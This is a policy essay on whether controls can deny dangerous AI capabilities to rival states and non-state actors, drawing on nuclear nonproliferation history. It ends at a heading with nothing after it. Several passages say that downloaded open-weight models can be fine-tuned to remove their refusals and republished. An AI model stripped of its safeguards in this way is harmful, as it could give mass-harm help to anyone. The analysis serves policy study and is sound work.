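# Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from states and from non-state actors

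## Two questions about denying AI

Nonproliferation means policies that stop or slow the spread of a dangerous capability to new holders. Governments developed these policies mainly for nuclear weapons, which nine states hold today and which, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever obtained. Some researchers and officials now propose something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). They worry about dangerous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that would substantially help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Mass harm here means an attack that kills very large numbers of people, directly or through its immediate consequences, or that disables a society's essential systems.

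Denying dangerous AI to others involves two questions. The first is whether controls can stop a rival state from obtaining frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The second is whether controls can stop terrorists, criminals and lone individuals from obtaining a model capable enough to cause mass harm.

The two can have different answers. Take a company that keeps a powerful model on its own servers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, report that some AI developers commit to securing their models against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. They also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. If both are right, the same security keeps a ransomware gang out and lets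 a foreign intelligence service in. (A commitment is weaker evidence than a defeated attack, and as of December 2025 the review knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model.)

A rival state could steal a dangerous AI capability without criminals also getting it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but that a state that has stolen AI secrets could guard them against further spread.

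A control can also fail in the opposite direction. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, might hinder a rival state's frontier programme but do nothing about a small group with a modest model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls these controls useless for preventing someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. She thinks they are much more realistic as a way to reduce how many players can build the largest computing clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

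### Weights, training and inference

Modern AI models contain a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output a given input produces. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both use computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or in operations performed.

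Training a model costs far more than running it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who already has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying that cost. Much of the argument about denial therefore concerns the weights, which are stored in a file that is easy to copy.

The need for "suitable hardware" still excludes some people. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that running and adapting the largest downloadable models takes substantial compute and expertise. They therefore expect the risk from frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

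An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and others use the model only through the developer's service. That service may be only a chat application, or it may include an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. It may also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to adapt a model for a particular purpose. In all these cases the developer can watch what customers do, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but after that it can do none of these things, and anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

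### Who might want it

A non-state actor is a person or group that is not a government. Four of the six classes below fit that description.

- **Lone actor:** one person, with no organisation behind them and usually little money.
- **Criminal group:** an organisation that breaks the law for profit, such as a ransomware gang.
- **Terrorist organisation:** a group that attacks civilians for political or religious ends.
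- **State-backed group:** a group outside government that a state funds, equips, directs or shelters.
- **Smaller state:** a government whose country lacks the chips and companies to train frontier models.
- **Major power:** a government whose country can train them, at present the United States or China.

The AI gap between smaller states and major powers is large. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026). Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, that the most powerful clusters and the vast majority of the top models are in the United States and China.

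Writers group these actors in different ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes "small pariah states" with terrorist groups as rogue actors, and recommends deterrence for superpowers but denial for rogues. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, classes organised criminal groups with state agencies as sophisticated adversaries, because either may be able to steal or copy what it cannot buy. Both groupings are reasonable for their purposes. You can judge who will answer a diplomatic protest from their legal status, and who can get past a given barrier from their resources.

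Tse and colleagues sort actors by resources alone. Ordinary users run models with off-the-shelf tools; skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine; professional teams can fully retrain one; and well-resourced actors have money, data and compute comparable to the developer's own. Their main concern is how these tiers interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and republish it, and ordinary users then need only download the result. What a lone actor can do therefore depends partly on what more capable people choose to release. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, makes a related point that models, talent, cloud services and open-source tools constantly cross the line between state and non-state actors, and that private companies are on both sides of it.

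### Four routes to a capability

An actor can train a model. This takes chips, electricity, data and skilled people, and the natural control is over chips.

An actor can steal or imitate someone else's AI model. Stealing means taking the weights, by hacking or with an insider's help. Imitating mostly means distillation, in which the actor sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on its answers to copy part of its ability. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the imitator needs only the answers.

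An actor can download a published model and pay only for the hardware to run it, or become a customer of a closed one. Chan puts the price of access to frontier models at several hundred dollars. With a closed model, the only barrier is the provider's willingness to check who the customer is and what they ask for.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls for preventing dangerous models from being trained, securing weights, limiting open release, and providing structured access, which gives a limited set of users controlled use of the system.

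Commey gives a simple way to calculate the routes' combined effect. Suppose each route has a constant chance per year of delivering an adequate model to some actor, independent of the other routes. The actor needs only whichever route succeeds first, so the yearly rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. As an invented example, suppose an actor would need on average five years to steal a suitable model (a rate of 0.2 per year) and one year to find a comparable one to download (a rate of 1). With both routes open, the average wait is 1/1.2 years, or ten months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait to twelve months, while ending publication, with theft still possible, would lengthen it to five years.

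Perfecting a control on a slow route helps very little while a fast route stays open. Assuming the routes are independent is too optimistic, though, because if the thief publishes the weights after a single theft, everyone can download them.

The table gives a starting position for each route and actor, before any new restriction. "Unsettled" marks the pairs where the answer depends on how well a particular control works or how much help a state gives.

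| Route | Lone actor | Criminal group | Terrorist organisation | State-backed group | Smaller state | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes |
| Steal or imitate one | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Likely |
| Download one | Smaller models at least | Smaller models at least | Smaller models at least | Smaller models at least | Smaller models at least | Any published model |
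| Use one as a customer | Unless refused | Unless refused | Unless refused | Unless refused | Unless refused | Unless refused |

Smaller states also look most like private organisations when they obtain AI by downloading it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries without specialised AI chips can download reduced versions of models that run on conventional servers, and so partly get around a hardware barrier they could not otherwise overcome. It acknowledges that this benefit cannot be separated from the security risk.

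### What would count as success

Denial means keeping an actor from obtaining a capability, either permanently or for a stated time. People who argue about whether it works often have different standards in mind. Some count it as a success only if the actor never gets the capability, while others are satisfied if the actor gets it later than it otherwise would have. Others want only to keep the number of holders small, whoever they are.

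Permanent denial is the hardest goal to meet, and for AI the difficulty depends on what is being denied. Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The frontier moves, and the cost of reaching it keeps rising, so a control on the largest clusters can keep excluding most of the world. A fixed capability, such as enough knowledge to help a novice engineer smallpox, gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it. She says it often takes only a couple of years for a task to go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop. The price of inference at a given level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

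Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful that restricting chips can keep dangerous AI from terrorists. They point to a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores, and conclude that restricting compute substantially limits what rogue actors can do. But the correlation shows that more compute brings more capability, not that the compute needed for a given level of capability will stay the same. A terrorist needs only that level, so Toner seems to have the stronger argument here, at least for any horizon longer than a few years.

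Delay is a much easier standard to meet. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability that appears first in a closed model would reach the public within about a year, provided someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it for defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

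The value of delaying a model's release depends on how soon each actor would find a substitute. In Commey's model, a release adds $q\,e^{-\lambda t}$ to an actor's expected capability at time $t$, where $q$ is how much the model would help that actor and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the actor would find a substitute without it. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. One year out, release therefore gives the adversaries about 39% of the model's full value to them and the defenders about 50% of its value to them. An opportunistic attacker with no other route to the capability gets nearly all of the model's value to them. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and different rates would change the comparison, but the ordering is plausible. Withholding a model affects lone actors and small groups most, and actors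 with the most alternatives least. It can also hold back defenders who have no alternatives, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers.

That is why Commey says a private head start for selected defenders helps only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

A government can keep the number of holders small even when it fails to deny a rival. If a rival state steals a frontier model and guards it well, denial has failed completely, but the number of holders has only gone from one to two, and criminal groups are no closer to having it. A small number matters because a handful of governments can watch one another, bargain and make threats. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about their own plan for deterrence between superpowers, which requires that destabilising capabilities stay with rational actors.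 The obvious weakness of aiming for few holders is that they may include the one a government most fears.

Chip controls can succeed by one standard and fail by another. If they slow a rival's largest training runs by two years but the rival eventually gets the capability, they have succeeded as delay and failed as permanent denial. If they also keep dozens of other countries from trying, they have kept the number of holders small. Against a terrorist group that downloads a two-year-old model, they may achieve nothing by any standard.

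Some of the disagreement over AI nonproliferation arises because advocates don't state what it should achieve. Toner reports that many of them sound in public as if they want a permanent regime to keep AI capabilities from terrorists. When she presses them, they turn out to want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, or to stop China from stealing American models. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception and do want a permanent regime.

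## How states obtained nuclear weapons despite controls

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists the nine as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The tenth, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil after the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance.

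The list of nuclear-armed states did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026, though their arsenals did. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 12,187 warheads existed in January 2026. That total keeps falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. North Korea went from 50 warheads to 60, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*, and has material for at least 30 more. Iran's nuclear programme has alarmed other governments for more than twenty years, but Iran still had no weapon in June 2026, when Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World's Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) described its conflict with the United States as one between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state.

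Officials in the 1960s expected many more states to obtain nuclear weapons. In early 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have them by 1973. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, reproduces the list in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The table compares the list with what happened.

| State | First weapon or test | On McNamara's list |
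|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Already armed |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Already armed |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Already armed |
| France | 1960 | Already armed |
| China | 1964 | Yes |
| Israel | 1967 | Yes |
| India | 1974 | Yes |
| South Africa | About 1980, given up from 1989 | Yes |
| Pakistan | First test 1998 | No |
| North Korea | First test 2006 | No |
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Sweden | Never | Yes |

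By 1973 only China and Israel had joined the four existing nuclear powers, for a total of six rather than the twelve McNamara's list implied. His list also omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which were much poorer than the four listed states that never built a weapon. Kennedy went further, publicly warning that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. The Central Intelligence Agency had expected one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but after India tested a device in 1974, it listed ten candidates. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built weapons since.

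These forecasters mostly assumed that a country able to build a bomb would build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to build one had yet chosen not to. But the Pentagon's 1963 memo also listed reasons why states might hold back (Knox and Squassoni 2021): cost, lack of military need, the law, reactions abroad, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread. In hindsight, those reasons look like a better guide to what states would do than the forecasters' assumption.

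### The treaty, the inspectors and the export rules

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between states that had tested nuclear weapons and states that had not. The nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and not to share weapons technology. The others promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both sides agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology.

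The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China declined to join, and so did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all of which had weapons programmes. Robichaud thinks the early treaty worked more as a signal than as a barrier. Membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975 and is now 191.

Under a basic agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state declares its nuclear materials and facilities, and IAEA inspectors check what it has declared. Inspectors can therefore miss undeclared activity, as became clear in the 1990s when the agency found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and quicker access but binds only the roughly 140 states that have accepted it.

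Inspections aim to detect a diversion of nuclear material to weapons early enough for other governments to step in, but even good inspections cannot physically stop it, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets members make their own nuclear fuel. Wood and colleagues calculate that an enrichment plant sized for a single commercial reactor could instead produce enough weapons material for dozens of bombs a year.

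Export controls came later, largely in reaction to India's test. In 1974 supplier countries adopted a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under IAEA inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also dates from 1974, wrote voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports, which governments then put into national law.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says that all but Iraq and Syria stopped well short of a weapon, either by choice or because others persuaded them. This makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was, because North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member, then later left and built weapons.

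### What a centrifuge does

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, for states and terrorists alike, is getting the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3% to 5% for a reactor, or about 90% for a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

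A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall, and a circulating current carries the lighter gas to one end and the heavier gas to the other. A single machine separates very little, so operators connect many of them, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the output.

Each centrifuge stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2 to 1.5, Wood and colleagues write. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, managed at most 1.004. To get from natural uranium to 90% you have to multiply the ratio about 1,260 times. If each step gains a factor of 1.2, that takes about 39 steps, and if each gains 1.004 it takes about 1,800. (This is a simplified sum, but Wood and colleagues give 30 to 40 stages for an early centrifuge design.)

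Fewer stages mean a much smaller plant. The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, had forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By comparison, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a basic centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

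A plant like that is also hard to find. Wood and colleagues say that a centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, looks like any other industrial building, and leaks too little gas to detect from more than a few kilometres away.

### Kemp's case that almost any state could do it

Kemp (2014) concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without any material that export controls could block. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, the technical requirements of the machine, and interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran (*3 Questions*, MIT News).

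According to Jenkins's summary of Kemp's study, thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and several of the others could have. Kemp thinks that technology was once a real barrier and that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing surpassed what a centrifuge needs. He finds that existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied.

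Kemp thinks controls still have some use, because they force a state to develop its own machine and spend time fixing the faults, and they can keep the best designs out of reach. He also thinks that running a research programme is still hard. In his view, Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because of their own politics and bureaucracy, and technical barriers make such weaknesses worse.

He cites once-secret American and British government studies, but one of the American ones only partly supports him. In *Nth Power Evaluation*, written at Oak Ridge, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) sorted countries without weapons programmes by industrial strength. They judged that all these countries could build a small centrifuge plant, but only the most industrialised could do so alone. Those in the middle would probably have to import some hardware. The least industrialised would have to buy finished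 centrifuges and bring in foreign advisers, and would struggle to pay the $43.5 million cost of one design for a small weapons facility. Levin et al. also thought that adequate inspections would probably prevent a country with no uranium ore of its own from building a secret plant.

Kemp claims that the barrier fell in the fifty years between the two studies. His $20 million is far less than $43.5 million in 1964 money, although the older figure may cover more of the work. The older study is therefore weak evidence about most countries today. It is better evidence about the very poorest, so "nearly all states" may be too strong.

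A more direct objection in *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* is that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, the countries that developed centrifuges on their own were mostly not the ones that most worried other governments. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges independently and never built a bomb.

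Kemp could reply that buying is quicker than inventing, so a purchase doesn't prove that the buyer couldn't have managed without it. I don't think the record settles this, because we can't know how Pakistan's programme would have gone without the foreign designs. That uncertainty makes his thirteen successes weaker evidence than they seem about a less industrialised state in a hurry.

### The Khan network

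Pakistan's centrifuge designs came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, an enrichment consortium of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. After India's 1974 nuclear test, he copied Urenco's blueprints and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan used the designs, and Khan's contacts among European suppliers, to build the plant that fuelled its first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, governments had had an understanding since 1960 that they would keep centrifuge technology secret. This did not stop Khan, because he had access to the drawings.

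Khan then began selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987, and Libya also bought from him. Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting. Several disaffected German engineers were helping it build a modified Urenco centrifuge, which it was testing just before the war of January 1991. North Korea's link to Khan came through Pakistan's interest in North Korean missile technology. By Khan's account, related in Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*, Prime Minister Bhutto took discs of centrifuge data to talks about that technology, and North Korean specialists worked in Pakistani laboratories in 1993 and 1994.

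Iran's programme ran in secret for more than 15 years until outsiders revealed it in 2002. Sokolski, in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, says that the United States had intelligence about Khan and did not act on it, and he describes the same reluctance over Israel and North Korea. If he is right, better detection alone would not have shut down Khan's network, because governments sometimes had other reasons not to act. Britain and the United States did persuade Libya to give up its equipment. The UN Security Council later required every state, in Resolution 1540, to control exports and make proliferation by private actors a crime, though Wood and colleagues say that poor countries find this hard to do.

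Khan's network was partly a private business, but all the customers named here were governments. Even with the blueprints, a buyer needed a building full of machines and years of work.

### Why so few states built the bomb

Technical controls are not the main reason most states lack nuclear weapons, since many of those states could make them. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. Fears that centrifuges would end the nuclear monopoly are more than half a century old. Time's *Atoms at Retail*, from the early 1960s, quoted a senator's warning that many nations could now produce weapons-grade material. Many could, but most of them did not go on to make weapons.

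Alliances have done better than controls at keeping states from building nuclear weapons. Robichaud describes how the United States offered protection to allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in Eastern Europe. On McNamara's list, Australia, Germany and Japan had American protection and did not build nuclear weapons, while China, India, Israel and South Africa had no comparable guarantee and did. Sweden is the exception, as it had no ally and still stopped pursuing them. Eight cases is a small sample, and Britain and France both built bombs as American allies.

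Pressure on unfriendly states has a more mixed record. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. In Sokolski's volume, Richard Cleary describes how the United States failed to stop Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel. Of those four, only Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so controls can fail to stop a state from making fuel without that state going on to build weapons.

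The remaining factor is demand. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Kemp similarly thinks most states would rather keep good economic and security ties than own a weapon they have no pressing use for. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty making their region free of nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks such treaties let neighbours show one another that they were not seeking the bomb, which removed one reason to want it.

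Demand is hard to isolate as an explanation, because controls and threats affect it. A government that expects sanctions, a long struggle with bad centrifuges and perhaps an air strike may decide that it doesn't want a bomb. Robichaud treats the causes as reinforcing one another, and I think he's right. Still, if controls and threats were the main reason states went without the bomb, it's hard to see why rich and capable countries like Japan and Sweden abstained while Pakistan went ahead.

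Demand for nuclear weapons can also rise. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at the Stockholm institute, told DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. The institute's researchers see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for their defence. Neither country has announced a bomb of its own, and people have predicted runaway proliferation many times before. But if few states have nuclear weapons because few want them, rising demand is more worrying than another centrifuge design.

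These explanations don't all carry over to a rival, meaning a hostile or competing state that badly wants the capability. Alliances give a government leverage mainly over its friends, because a rival has no protection from it to lose. Lack of demand can't restrain a state that already wants the capability. So the large number of states without nuclear weapons is poor evidence that controls can stop a rival, including controls on AI chips, the nearest counterpart to enrichment equipment.

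Technical controls can only slow a rival down, and nobody can be sure by how much. In 1949 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1950, but it tested one in 1949. Among the states that sought centrifuges abroad, Pakistan and North Korea got weapons. Iraq's programme was still unfinished when Iraq lost the 1991 war and UN teams destroyed the programme. Libya gave up its equipment, and Iran still had no bomb 39 years after its first delivery from Khan. Controls deserve only part of the credit for Iran, because sanctions, war and its own choices also mattered a lot. In Iraq and Libya, delay was enough because something else ended the programme before it finished.

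## Why no non-state group has obtained a nuclear weapon

No non-state group is publicly known to have obtained centrifuges, as Libya and Iraq did before giving them up or losing them, though a few groups have tried to get a bomb. A group could get one by making fissile material and building a weapon with it, by stealing or buying the material or a finished weapon, or by receiving a weapon from a government.

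Specialists disagree about how hard the bomb itself is to build. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, cites a 1977 US government study which found that a few people with a modest machine shop and no classified documents could potentially make a crude one. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, which Bunn also worked on, calls it plausible that a technically sophisticated group could do it. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is hugely exaggerated. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he cites two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory who doubt that any such group could build a bomb. But even those who think a group could build one assume that it already has enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so everyone treats getting the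 material as the first barrier.

### Making the material

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) says that producing fissile material is well beyond the ability of even the most sophisticated terrorist organisation. That claim needs some defence, because if Kemp is right that a basic centrifuge plant can be small and cheap, a large armed group with a rich backer could conceivably afford one.

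A government mostly gives a weapons programme time and safety. It can employ engineers at one site for a decade, get uranium openly, and defend the site, and its own police won't raid it. When outsiders exposed Iran's secret programme, Iran didn't have to shut it down. A private group has to hide from every police force, including the local one, and discovery would probably end the project. Even a government's protection may not be enough. Libya had Khan's blueprints and parts and still failed to build a weapon.

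Al-Qaeda had its best sanctuary, Taliban-ruled Afghanistan, for about five years. The Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 but had lost most of that territory by the end of 2017. A group that ruled territory undisturbed for twenty years might be able to enrich uranium, but by then it would be a state in most respects that matter here.

### Stealing or buying it

A group that can't make fissile material has to get it from someone who can. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at roughly 1.39 million kilograms in 2013, and one crude weapon would need a tiny fraction of that.

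Finished weapons are the less promising target. Mueller points out that some bombs wreck themselves if anyone tampers with them, and that a state can store the components in separate vaults and require several codes and two people to use a weapon. The risk of loose weapons was probably greatest in December 1991, when the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, observed that even if the Soviet Union kept control of 99% of its weapons, it could still lose 250. American money and Russian cooperation then brought the tactical weapons back to Russia from the other former Soviet republics. Allison (2018) says in *Nuclear Terrorism* that nobody had found a loose weapon in the twenty-five years since.

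Bomb material has had much weaker protection. When Bunn wrote in 2006, some research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had a night watchman and a chain-link fence. No binding global standard existed, so security varied widely between countries.

Bunn explains that the weakest sites matter so much because thieves tend to strike where they expect to succeed. A site with enough material for a thousand bombs is therefore little more dangerous than one with enough for ten, but each extra site adds a chance that one of them is weak enough to rob. If, hypothetically, each site had a 1% chance of being that weak, the chance of at least one weak site would be 63% with 100 sites and 40% with 50. Closing sites also lets a government spend more on guarding each remaining one and leaves fewer employees for thieves to bribe.

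Governments have removed weapons-usable material from many of the countries that held it. According to Allison, 52 states had such material in 1991, 38 in 2009, and 24 in 2016. Since 2004, operators have shut down more than fifty civilian research reactors or converted them to fuel that can't make a bomb. In 2010 Ukraine still had about fifteen bombs' worth of material, some of it in Sevastopol and Kharkov. The last of it left the country in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and government authority collapsed in parts of the east.

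Consolidation has limits. Bunn warns that determined thieves may respond to better guards by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and that a site in Pakistan needs more protection than the same site in Canada. The United States and Russia ended most of their joint work on securing material after 2014. Consolidation and better security also do not recover material that someone already took and hid.

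Instead of raiding a reactor, a group can try to buy stolen nuclear material, as al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both did. The main obstacle seems to be that buyers and sellers can't find or trust each other. Either may be a swindler, a killer or an undercover police officer. Bunn found no known case involving stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium in which the seller had a real buyer or came close to finding one. He adds that this may be selection bias, since the police are least likely to catch thieves who have a buyer.

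### What has gone missing

The IAEA keeps the main public record, its Incident and Trafficking Database, to which member states report voluntarily. It contained 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA considers a link to trafficking or malicious use likely in 359 cases and absent or unlikely in 3,147. It has too little information to judge the other 1,120.

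The items missing in these incidents are mostly radioactive sources for industry and medicine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Such sources could contaminate a street but couldn't produce a nuclear explosion. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14% of the incidents involve nuclear material of any kind.

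Material that might serve in a weapon is rarer still. The latest public count seems to be in Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, which lists 290 trafficking cases since 1993, 12 involving enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. Bunn reported 18 confirmed seizures by 2005. The counts differ, perhaps because the later one leaves out seizures where the IAEA saw no sign of trafficking.

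Thefts and attempted thefts make up 730 of the 4,626 incidents. Almost 55% of them, about 400, happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade that share rose to nearly 70%. In more than 59% of the transport thefts, or about 240 cases, nobody has recovered the material. (Some news reports give 400 as the number unrecovered, but that is the total number of transport thefts.)

The yearly count of incidents reported to the IAEA rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. The agency attributed the rise to states reporting older incidents late, according to its release reprinted in Environment Africa Magazine's *Global Atomic Energy Agency IAEA reveals about 55 of 4626 nuclear* (2026). The IAEA (2025) thought three of the 147 incidents in 2024 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

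These figures suggest there is no large market in bomb material, but they could miss a hidden one because states report only the losses they notice and choose to disclose. If an employee takes a few grams at a time from a large plant, the theft may never be noticed.

### What al-Qaeda did

The American-Russian assessment names only three groups or movements that have systematically sought nuclear weapons: al-Qaeda, militants in Russia's North Caucasus, and Aum Shinrikyo. Al-Qaeda's effort is the most studied, but the basic facts are still in dispute.

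In 1998 Osama bin Laden called getting nuclear weapons a religious duty. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's investigation after the September 2001 attacks, thinks he meant it. His paper *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* describes a patient effort over about ten years to steal or build a nuclear bomb. Al Qaeda's most senior leaders ran the effort and hid it from the rest of the organisation. Mowatt-Larssen says these leaders had little interest in crude poisons, and that bin Laden's deputy cancelled a cyanide attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better".

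The best-known alleged purchase was in Sudan in the early 1990s. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium and that a test in Cyprus showed it to be genuine. Mueller says the story comes entirely from one defector who had stolen from al-Qaeda, and that the supposed buyer denies it happened. Even if Harmouch is right, genuine uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb.

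In August 2001 two Pakistani nuclear scientists met bin Laden. Harmouch considers their organisation's ties to al-Qaeda a serious danger, and thinks the group might have obtained a working device if the United States had not invaded Afghanistan. Pakistani intelligence officers called the talks "academic". According to Mueller, the scientists knew how to process fissile material but not how to design a bomb. That knowledge was useless to al-Qaeda, which had no processing plant.

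After the invasion, American experts went through the documents al-Qaeda had left behind and found no sign that it had fissile material. A file on one of its computers showed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical work. This is weaker evidence than Mueller suggests, since a secret programme would not appear in an ordinary budget, but nobody has produced a larger budget. The evidence fits the view that al-Qaeda's leaders badly wanted a bomb but had made almost no progress towards one.

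Non-state groups may still want a nuclear weapon. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, cites recent statements, including a 2022 book by a dead al-Qaeda deputy leader who urged jihadists to seek tactical nuclear weapons, and a 2023 book by the group's current de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, on the deterrent value of weapons of mass destruction. She also points to new training camps in Afghanistan and weaker American intelligence there. This is evidence of motive and opportunity, but it doesn't show that al-Qaeda has a source of nuclear material.

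### Being given a weapon

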